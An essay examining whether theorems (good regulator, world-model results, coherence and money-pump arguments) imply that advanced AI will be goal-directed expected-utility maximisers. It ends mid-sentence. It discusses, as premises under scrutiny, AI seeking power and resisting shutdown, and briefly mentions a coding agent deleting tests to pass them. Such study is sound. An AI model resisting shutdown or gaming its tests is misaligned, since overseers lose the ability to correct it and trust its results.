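Conant and Ashby called anything that keeps outcomes steady a regulator, such as an airport control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls its temperature. Their theorem assumes that the states of the system occur with fixed probabilities, that the regulator responds directly to the actual state, and that the state and the response together determine the outcome. It also assumes that success means making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the same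 thing happens every time:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

The conclusion is that the simplest of the most successful regulators gives one fixed response to each state. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by using the response with the more common outcome more often, so it isn't one of the most successful regulators. If both responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random is a needless complication.

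Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than the title of their paper suggests. They call a regulator a model if its responses follow from the system's states by a fixed rule, and the rule may be trivial. For example, if a greenhouse stays at the same temperature in all weather as long as its window is shut, a device that always keeps the window shut counts as a model of the weather. They also concede that some of the most successful regulators are not models, although these are all "unnecessarily complex". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute what it shows. A comment on a later post about the theorem quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck because the paper does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*,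 argues that because the definition is so permissive, the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He then proved a better version, which has four hypotheses:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in terms of expected utility.
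- Information arrives in two parts, and the regulator must store what it needs from the first part until the second arrives.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second part can set many different tasks, so that any two different states of belief about the system would call for different actions in at least one task.

A night nurse who writes a handover note is in a similar position. She doesn't know what the day staff will need to decide, so she has to record any difference that might change a patient's treatment. If she must also keep the note as short as possible, she has to leave out differences that never would. Wentworth shows that under similar conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond one-to-one with the probabilities it should assign to the states of the system. This is much closer to what we usually mean by a "model" than a shut window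 is. But the theorem assumes that the regulator decides perfectly and uses as little memory as possible, and no real AI system does either.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, drop the condition about memory and ask what an agent must know to cope when its environment changes. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its score depends on, that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and that the agent decides optimally under a very large set of changes to the environment. For almost all such tasks, someone could then work out from the agent's decisions which things in the environment cause which, and with what probabilities. They also prove that an agent that scores slightly below the best possible still reveals an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.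 But the first assumption excludes a robot that moves things around to reach its goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covered agents that do change their surroundings. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and in which the probabilities don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and does not act at random. It must also be good at reaching goals with up to $n$ steps, in the sense that its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state, and $\hat P$ the estimate that a researcher can extract from the agent's choices. Then

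$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The researcher gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, a robot with a door that sticks can meet its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most 60 times in 100 tries, or by pressing a green button and then having it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button paired with the more likely result. If the researcher raises the number and the robot switches from green to red at about 70, the door must open on about 70% of tries.

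The formula also shows how much competence the theorem needs. If $P$ is 50% and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals with 101 steps, 25 points for goals with 10, and a useless 75 points for goals with two. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. Neither the first theorem's hypothesis about long goals nor its conclusion holds for these agents. People might well build them for simple jobs, but not to run a long project.

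Richens and colleagues also tested a more realistic violation of the hypothesis, using agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Yet the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on competence at every goal, although it comes from one small artificial environment.

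Two other hypotheses, that the agent observes everything and never acts at random, looked more serious, since many real systems violate both. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved the theorem without them. The new version has a somewhat larger error, about 12 points instead of 7 in the example with 101 steps, and requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An engineer therefore can't avoid the conclusion just by making the agent's choices random.

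The claim that capable agents must contain a world model has better support now than in 1970, but its meaning has also changed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use the term for information that someone could extract from the agent's choices, and they add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An author whose argument requires agents that plan needs separate support for the claim that they do.

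## Coherence theorems and the argument from avoidable loss

The coherence argument is the best-known attempt to get from theorems to a prediction about how advanced AI will behave. Thornley, posting as EJT, puts it roughly like this:

1. Theorems show that any agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
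3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be an expected-utility maximiser.

"Liable" here means only that there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would pursue a dominated strategy, even if that situation never arises. People usually then infer that such an AI will be goal-directed, seek power and resist being switched off.

The argument is attractive because it seems to draw a strong conclusion from weak assumptions. Yudkowsky opens his Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. He answers that an agent that departs from expected utility must somewhere be throwing away things it wants. A clever machine would presumably stop doing that, whatever it wanted.

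Thornley's objection is that premise 1 is false, because nobody has proved any such theorem.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Write $X \succ Y$ if the agent prefers X to Y, and $X \succeq Y$ if it likes X at least as much as Y. Write $pX + (1-p)Z$ for the lottery that gives X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent is an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

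- Completeness: for any X and Y, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any Z and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin flip between coffee and water to a coin flip between tea and water.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$. Someone who prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to a broken leg, should accept some tiny risk of a broken leg to get $20 instead of $10, but should refuse a large one.

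This theorem identifies the preferences that have a certain shape. It does not involve losses, so it leaves open whether agents with other preferences come to any harm. Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with other triangles.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to take X or Y will take one of them, but its choice doesn't show that it meets this requirement, because indifference is only one way to lack a preference. A traveller who is indifferent between two identical hotel rooms will take whichever is a dollar cheaper. The same traveller may have no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week in the Alps, and still have none when the price of Lisbon falls by $20. Completeness rules out this second kind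 of case, called a preferential gap, in which the lack of preference survives a small improvement to one of the options.

No utility function can represent this kind of gap in an agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why using pizza toppings as an example. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for pepperoni.

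Some of the other theorems people cite are about losses, but they constrain only beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and wins exactly $1 whatever the weather. Dutch book arguments, as these are called, give her a reason to correct her probabilities, but no reason to prefer a trip to Lisbon over one to the Alps.

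### The complete class theorem

A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald comes closest to establishing premise 1. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Wheat earns her $9,000 in a wet summer and $1,000 in a dry one, sorghum earns $1,000 in a wet summer and $9,000 in a dry one, and maize earns $4,000 either way. If she cares only about profit, growing maize is a dominated strategy, because planting half the field with wheat and half with sorghum would earn $5,000 in either case.

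Maize also fails to maximise her expected profit, whatever she thinks about the weather. If the chance of a wet summer is $p$, the expected profit in thousands of dollars is $1 + 8p$ for wheat and $9 - 8p$ for sorghum, and at least one of these is always 5 or more. If maize earned $6,000 instead, it would no longer be dominated and would be the best crop for any $p$ between 3/8 and 5/8. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero chance.

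This result is about dominated strategies, but the example assumed that the farmer measures everything in dollars. Suppose she also cares about the birds that nest in her fields, and has no rate at which she would exchange birds for money. The proof treats each policy as a point on a graph, with its value in a wet summer on one axis and its value in a dry summer on the other. It then uses a straight line to separate the farmer's policy from every point that would beat it, and the slope of that line gives the probabilities. As Thornley points out, an agent with incomplete preferences has no single number for each outcome. The proof therefore can't plot her policies or derive probabilities from them.

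The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In a comment a year after his post, Thornley gives what he calls a crude summary of Shah's response. According to that summary, Shah agrees about the mathematics but thinks the only mistake was leaving out the words "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences", which he considers benign.

Thornley answers that these words are crucial, because completeness and transitivity are a major part of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish. Anyone who assumes them has already assumed half of the axioms. The theorem gives a reader no reason to expect complete and transitive preferences in advanced AI. If she has some other reason to expect them, the theorem establishes the rest of the conclusion, and Shah's description is fair. Thornley also cautions that AI trained in the standard way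 may turn out to maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that AI that doesn't may still be dangerous.

### A money pump for cyclic preferences

A critic in the comments on EJT's post offered an argument for the missing axioms. If an agent's preferences run in a circle, the critic would charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If it has no preference between two things, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle. The critic concluded that an agent that won't accept such losses must have complete and transitive preferences, and that the complete class theorem then implies that it maximizes expected utility.

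This reply relies on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Money pumps depend on assumptions about what the agent knows and how it decides, so they are not theorems. But if they work, they are an independent reason to expect the axioms to hold.

Suppose a booking program prefers seat A on a train to seat B, B to C, and C to A, and each change of seat costs one cent. It starts in C. It pays a cent to move to B, another to move to A, and a third to move back to C. It is now in the seat it started in and has lost three cents, which it could have avoided by staying there. If nothing stops it, it will keep trading, and a million trades will cost $10,000.

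A program that looks ahead can escape this simple version. If it is told there will be exactly three offers, it can work out that accepting the second would lead it to accept the third, leaving it back at C with three cents gone. It prefers B with one cent gone, so it refuses the second offer.

But someone can arrange the offers differently. Suppose they first offer the program seat A for one cent. If it refuses, it can take seat B for free, and if it refuses that too, it can choose either A or C for free. The program reasons backwards from the last step, where it would choose C over A. Refusing B would therefore get it C, and it prefers B. Refusing the first offer would then get it B, and it would rather pay a cent for A. So it pays for a seat it could have had for free. It could avoid this by resolving from the start to refuse twice and then take A, but then it would have to choose A over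 C, against its preference.

Cyclic preferences are therefore a handicap for an agent that can meet offers like these. However, Thornley replied to his critic that ruling out cycles doesn't establish transitivity. An agent may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring either A to C or C to A.

If the agent is indifferent between A and C, there is another money pump. The agent pays a dollar to go from C to B, and another dollar to go from B to A. Someone then offers it a dollar to go back to C, and it accepts because it likes A and C equally. It ends up back at C with a dollar less than it started with.

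If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, exploiting it takes a different money pump. Someone offers it a free choice between A and C. If it takes C, they sell it B for a cent and then A for another cent, so it has paid two cents for something it could have had for nothing. Thornley answered that an agent that knew about the later offers would foresee these trades and take A at the start. It would even pay a cent for A to avoid those offers. He was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, although the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it had. He also said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI will know in advance what trades are coming. If it won't, the pump works, and there may be some pressure towards transitivity as well.

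### A money pump for preferential gaps

The money pump for completeness matters most to the coherence argument. Thornley credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose an assistant program is booking a holiday for its owner. A is a week in Lisbon, A− is the same week for $20 more, and B is a week in the Alps. The program prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It has already booked A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against the program's preferences, so it may accept both. If it does, the owner pays $20 more for the same week in Lisbon.

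But here, unlike with the train seats, the program's preferences don't push it into the loss. It could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the program has given up A, it will refuse A− and keep the trip to the Alps.

Thornley also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. C can't also be worse than A, because the agent would have seen this coming and kept A. Taking C therefore doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because if it preferred B to C, then C would be worse than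 B and B worse than A, and by transitivity C would be worse than A.

A commenter found a case in which following the policy as first stated leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent turns down $50 in favor of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $200. The ticket loses, and then someone offers the agent $45 for it. Under the policy, the agent can't accept, because $45 is worse than the $50 it turned down, so it is left with nothing. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. The agent can now take the $45. It ends up with less than $50, but only because it was unlucky, and that gives it no reason to change its preferences.

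The policy also takes up memory, since the agent has to remember what it has turned down. Another commenter urged Thornley to ask whether the agent would do better to use that memory for something else. A program that books holidays can easily store this record, but an agent that makes millions of small choices might need less memory if it settled on a ranking.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in his 2022 book on money pumps. According to Thornley, Gustafsson starts from the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. When the program holds B and someone offers A−, the original price for Lisbon is no longer available. The program doesn't prefer B to A−, so on this principle swapping is not irrational. Yet making both swaps is irrational, because it wastes $20. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must include at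 least one irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up A for B. He concludes that a rational agent has to avoid any position in which it might choose between B and A−. He then constructs a pump in which avoiding such positions forces an agent with a gap in its preferences into a loss.

Thornley replies that Gustafsson aims to show what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict what advanced AI will do. Used as a prediction, Gustafsson's principle would be the claim that advanced AI will choose without regard to the options it has turned down. This is false of any AI that follows Thornley's policy, and such an AI would have a good reason to follow it. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't help the coherence argument either.

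This reply seems right. It shows that a capable agent can keep its gaps without wasting anything, which defeats the claim that it must lose them, but it leaves open how likely such an agent is.

### Whether the gaps would close anyway

Even if an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences, its behaviour may come to look like that of an expected-utility maximiser. In the comments on EJT's post, Charlie Steiner argued that Thornley's policy tends to have this effect. Once the program has chosen Lisbon over the Alps, it can never choose a more expensive Alpine trip over that Lisbon trip. Each choice limits the later ones, and after enough of them an observer might be unable to tell the program from one with complete preferences. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory is only about behaviour, so if an agent acts as if its preferences are complete, they are complete for the purposes of the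 theorems.

Thornley agreed that after a sufficiently wide variety of choices the agent has to act as if its preferences were complete, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer can see the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the program swaps Lisbon for the Alps, swaps back, and then refuses the Alps with $20 off. It isn't indifferent, because it would have taken the discount, and it doesn't prefer one of the trips, because it wouldn't have swapped in both directions.

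Wentworth and Lorell make the stronger argument that agents with gaps will tend to make commitments that close them. They treat such an agent as a committee in which any member can veto a trade. Suppose one member ranks anchovy pizza first, then pepperoni, then mushroom, and another ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy belongs.

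In a simplified version of their example, the agent starts half of its evenings with a mushroom pizza that it can swap for anchovy, and the other half with an anchovy pizza that it can swap for pepperoni. Each swap makes one member of the committee worse off, so the agent refuses both. But it could commit in advance to some other plan:

| Plan | When it starts with mushroom | When it starts with anchovy | Complete ranking that fits |
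|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom | Anchovy | None |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

If the agent accepts both swaps, it eats anchovy half the time, as before, and the rest of the time it has pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both committee members prefer this. (If the two kinds of evening aren't equally common, the agent can still make a similar improvement by accepting one swap only some of the time.) So refusing both swaps looks like a waste, and each of the other three plans is one that an agent with complete preferences would also follow.

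Whether this is a waste depends on an unsettled question about incomplete preferences. On any given evening, accepting the swap doesn't give the agent anything it prefers to what it already had. The improvement appears only when we ignore which evening is which and compare the overall chances. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the overall chances should decide the choice, so an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it prefers. They reject the view that it may decline such a gamble whenever the alternative is certain not to turn out worse. If they are right, an agent that has incomplete preferences and can commit in advance shouldn't refuse both swaps.

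Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a better plan without giving up its gaps. If it knows that it will be able to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both trades. Where the trades don't form a chain like this, it will still sometimes choose anchovy and sometimes not. An agent that doesn't look ahead would miss the pepperoni, but it wouldn't know that, so it would have no reason to change. Somebody with more foresight, such as its designer, would have to make the commitment for it. Thornley accepts that training might do this even when nobody wants it to. But then the gaps close because of how people built the agent, and designers who want to keep them can try to.

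Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that rules like Thornley's look good mainly because the examples are so small. Thornley responded that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and compare it with its other options in the usual way. This led to a dispute about what counts as a dominated strategy under uncertainty. Another participant wanted a strict standard, under which a plan is dominated if some alternative might turn out better and cannot turn out worse.

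Thornley pointed out that with preferential gaps this standard leads in a circle. Compare four options:

- the Alps for certain
- a coin flip that gives the Alps at $20 extra on heads and Lisbon at $20 off on tails
- Lisbon for certain
- a coin flip that gives Lisbon at $20 extra on heads and the Alps at $20 off on tails

The Alps for certain beats the coin flip below it, because it is better on heads and not worse on tails. That coin flip beats Lisbon for certain, because it is better on tails and not worse on heads. By the same reasoning, Lisbon for certain beats the last option, and the last option beats the Alps for certain. An agent that followed the strict standard would therefore have cyclic preferences, the kind that money pumps exploit most reliably.

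### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formally analyzes agents whose preferences stay incomplete. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. Under his rule, the agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is acceptable now. Like Thornley's policy, this rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against its preferences.

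The rule builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. It requires only that preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it:

$$X_1 \succeq X_2 \succeq \cdots \succeq X_n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } X_n \succ X_1$$

The train seat example violates this condition, but the holiday example doesn't. Petersen shows that even an agent with no foresight can't be forced into a sure loss if it satisfies this condition and faces no uncertainty. He also proves that if the agent can plan and follows his rule, it is fully invulnerable, even under uncertainty.

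He then asks whether an agent that follows the rule for long enough will come to act as if its preferences were complete. He thinks it won't if it understands the whole series of choices from the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

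If the agent faces choices it hadn't thought of, its earlier choices can start to restrict its later ones. Petersen proves that this restriction has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then the agent always remains free to choose among at least one option from each group. The holiday program would learn to pick the cheapest trip to Lisbon and the cheapest trip to the Alps, but could still choose either of those two.

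Petersen's proof of the limit assumes that the groups are entirely separate, but in many ordinary gaps they aren't. A traveller who can't choose between Lisbon and the Alps would probably choose Lisbon if it were $2,000 cheaper. She can then compare the discounted Lisbon trip with both the full-price one and the Alps, though she can't compare those two with each other, so the proof doesn't cover her preferences.

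Wentworth's objection to Petersen concerns the mule. He says that, for practical purposes, the agent's actions matter, not which plans it found acceptable at the start, and that once it has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the gaps in its preferences close as soon as it starts on the plan. This matters a great deal for keeping an AI willing to shut down, but less for the coherence argument, because Petersen's agent still avoids every sure loss without first having to rank all its options.

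### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

Premise 2, that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, has received less attention than premise 1, though Bales examines it closely. He argues that we shouldn't expect advanced AI to be completely immune to money pumps, because immunity has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they look.

Cyclic preferences do no harm if nobody exploits them. To run the money pump with the train seats, someone has to know the program's preferences, have the seats to trade, and want to take its money. A fraudster could also exploit an AI with perfectly coherent preferences by lying to it. The effort of removing every cycle could instead go into making the system better at something else. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in much detail.

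Bales adds that competitive organisations often tolerate cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing between sites X, Y and Z for a new factory. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies that decide by majority vote still survive, presumably because they seldom meet anyone who can exploit the cycle, or because voting has advantages that make up for it.

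An AI with cyclic preferences even has a reason to keep them. Suppose it is designing its successor, and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It might break the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales also considers whether there is a money pump for every axiom, and finds that nobody has one for continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to avoid any chance of some disaster, however tiny the chance. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little more safety for each cent.

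He still thinks that the prospect of losses will probably push advanced AI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often and where others are likely to exploit it. This claim is much weaker than premise 2, but it fits the examples better. A trading program that deals with strangers all day has far more reason to get rid of its cycles than a program that chooses train seats once a week.

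### Avoiding loss and caring about outcomes

Avoidable loss is a reason to expect that advanced AI will not have cyclic preferences among things it often trades. This reason doesn't depend on any of the theorems, so Thornley's post doesn't weaken it. It may also count against some other violations of transitivity if the AI can't foresee the offers it will get. It gives much less support to completeness, since an agent that remembers what it has turned down can keep gaps in its preferences without wasting anything. Designers or training might still close those gaps, and how likely that is depends on how people build these systems.

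Whether an agent is wasting anything also depends on what it cares about, as with Grace's assistant and the gym membership. Thornley describes an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. This is a waste if the agent cares about the flavour, but may not be if it cares about the sequence of trades. We have to assume that it cares about the flavour to predict that it will stop.

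The same is true of the risk argument's premise that some AI systems will be goal-directed. A system that follows fixed rules without caring about the results never pursues a dominated strategy, because no result is worse than another in any respect it cares about. One of Thornley's critics objected that if avoiding dominated strategies is all that matters, a rock does it perfectly. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between all its options, so its preferences are complete. It is therefore an expected-utility maximiser, even though it does nothing.

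## Selection pressure as a ground of its own

Even a rock counts as an expected-utility maximiser, so the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of some perfectly harmless things. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that it is true of every possible agent. Given any policy, we can define the utility of taking action $a$ after a history $h$ (everything that has happened so far) like this:

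$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent scores 1 at every step while it follows the policy and 0 forever after its first departure, so any other behaviour scores less. If the drop weren't permanent, the agent might gain by departing once, say to avoid destruction, and collecting more points later. This scoring rule works for a robot that constantly twitches as well as for one that builds factories. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, since it doesn't seem to want anything a trader could take.

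Shah concludes that we can't infer that a system has goals from its intelligence alone. A system might understand exactly how to change the world and never act on what it knows. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but points out that this is now an argument about what people build, so it needs evidence about people.

Several people have made arguments that appeal to selection pressure, which is any process, such as training, design or competition, that makes systems with a certain trait more common. If selection pressure favours goal-directed AI, it supports the premise that some AI systems will be goal-directed, whether or not the theorem applies.

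### A change in probability

Grace argues that coherence can shift probabilities without ruling anything out. She also argues that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behaviour. Suppose a creature called Alex twitches because its urges conflict. Shah's utility function fits the twitching, but Alex doesn't want to make those particular twitches. If it can notice the conflict and change itself, it probably will, and then it will behave differently.

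Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will compromise. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second is much more likely to drive off.

Pressure towards coherence can work in three ways. Grace's assistant program ended up paying $6 a week for a gym membership no better than the one it had bought for $5. First, the program might detect this and correct itself. Second, its makers might correct it, or a training process that rewards saving money might do so without anyone spotting the fault. Third, a rival program that doesn't waste the dollar might take its customers. Grace works through only the first and says she expects the others to be similar.

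Grace then argues that a system that becomes more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too. Suppose a creature collects coloured balls, but hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth 10 blue ones, 15, or something in between. Someone could sell it a red ball for 15 blue ones and buy it back for 10. If the creature corrects this, it will more likely settle on a value of about 12 than come to like some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste fewer balls, and so be better at collecting them. She also imagines a company that rotates three chief executives with different plans. Even if they don't try to thwart each other, they will spend a lot of effort undoing each other's work.

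A program that values red balls at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days isn't incoherent, so it faces no internal pressure to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and her program buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money.

Grace admits that nobody knows how strong these forces are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become more coherent, yet many still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She gives this little weight because computers have quickly learned other things that took humans just as long. In her summary for AI Impacts, she writes that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

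In the comments on Grace's post, Shah largely agreed with her. Grace had distinguished having goals weakly, as Alex does, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to acquire strong ones, though he didn't know how much effect this would have. He objected to an earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has at least weak goals". He thought this step was probably all right in practice, but he had often heard people treat it as a consequence of the mathematics.

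In the same thread, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection, that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real system, as opposed to a mathematical model, to be an expected-utility maximiser. Video game characters die when their health points run out, and someone could prove theorems about health points, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another commenter replied that theorems showing that doctors should ration care by some such number would be a great advance. Ngo agreed about rationing care, but not about designing livers. His objection seems strong against any precise prediction that AI will come to maximise a utility function. It is weaker against the looser claim that a system with conflicting aims will often have reason to settle the conflict.

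### Where the first goals might come from

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah gives his own argument that a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. People build AI to get things done, and the more capable it is, the more sense it makes to leave the decisions to it. A shopkeeper who has to approve every order gains much less from an ordering program than one who can tell it to keep the shelves full. A program that searches for ways to reach a goal may also find some that its owner would not have thought of.

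However, Shah says that this outcome is "not set in stone", whereas it would be if a theorem implied it. The shopkeeper and her program together have to pursue a goal, but the program needn't have a long-term one. She might decide each morning what the shop needs and let the program plan only for that day. If mathematics guaranteed that every intelligent system had goals, the only way to make AI safe would be to give it good ones, but if goals come from economic incentives, designers can also look for useful systems that don't have them. So replacing the theorem with the economic argument affects what people should do about the risk as well as how likely they should think it is.

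The incentives may not all favour more goal-directed systems. Grace argued in 2022 that if systems close to utility maximisation are hard to control, customers will notice the side effects and prefer less goal-directed ones. She suggested that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expected the market to favour a level of goal-directedness that gets users most of what they want without too much damage. That level may still be too high for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the users.

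Some of Shah's critics have since argued that the way companies train AI is a more direct source of goals. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding agent has 50 steps in which to make a faulty program pass its tests. In one attempt, it changes a setting, changes it back, changes it again and runs out of steps. In another, it finds and repairs the fault in 30 steps. Training strengthens whatever produced the second attempt. Repeated on many thousands of different programs, this may produce an agent that reliably gets tests to pass in varied situations, which is what it means to be goal-directed. The agent will also undo and redo its own changes less often, because that uses up steps.

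This argument doesn't start by assuming that the agent cares about outcomes, so it fills the gap that Shah identified. It also describes something that already happens. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) explains that reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before they answer. The same paper argues that goal-directed systems will nevertheless be hard to produce, because systems that optimise a fixed quantity have measure zero among all the ways a system could change over time. But the rarity of such systems among all possibilities is little guide to whether a search will find one. Grammatical sentences are a minute fraction of all strings of letters, and language models easily learn to produce them.

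A score given at the end of a task rewards results within that task, but doesn't directly reward plans that go beyond it. If the scorer also penalises an agent for deleting the tests or ignoring its instructions, training favours agents that respect some limits on how they get results. So outcome-based training is good evidence that companies will produce systems that pursue goals within the sort of task they train on, but it is much less certain how far those goals will extend to other situations.

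### What selection requires

Arguments from selection have their own assumptions, though they don't need the axioms of the coherence theorems. Some systems must have the trait in question and others must lack it. Those that have it must keep it or pass it on. Lacking it must put a system at a disadvantage. And the selection must take place in situations like the ones we want to make predictions about.

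Economists have studied these conditions closely in financial markets. In papers published in 1992 and 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined whether foolish traders go broke and leave the sensible ones in charge. A repeated bet on a fair coin shows how the selection works. Alice believes that heads has a 60% chance, and Bob correctly believes 50%. Each starts with $100 and bets all their money every round, divided between heads and tails according to their beliefs. They then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

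In the first round, Alice puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and Bob puts $50 on each. If the coin lands heads, she gets 60/110 of the $200 pot, which is about $109, and he gets about $91. If it lands tails, she gets about $89 and he gets $111. Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

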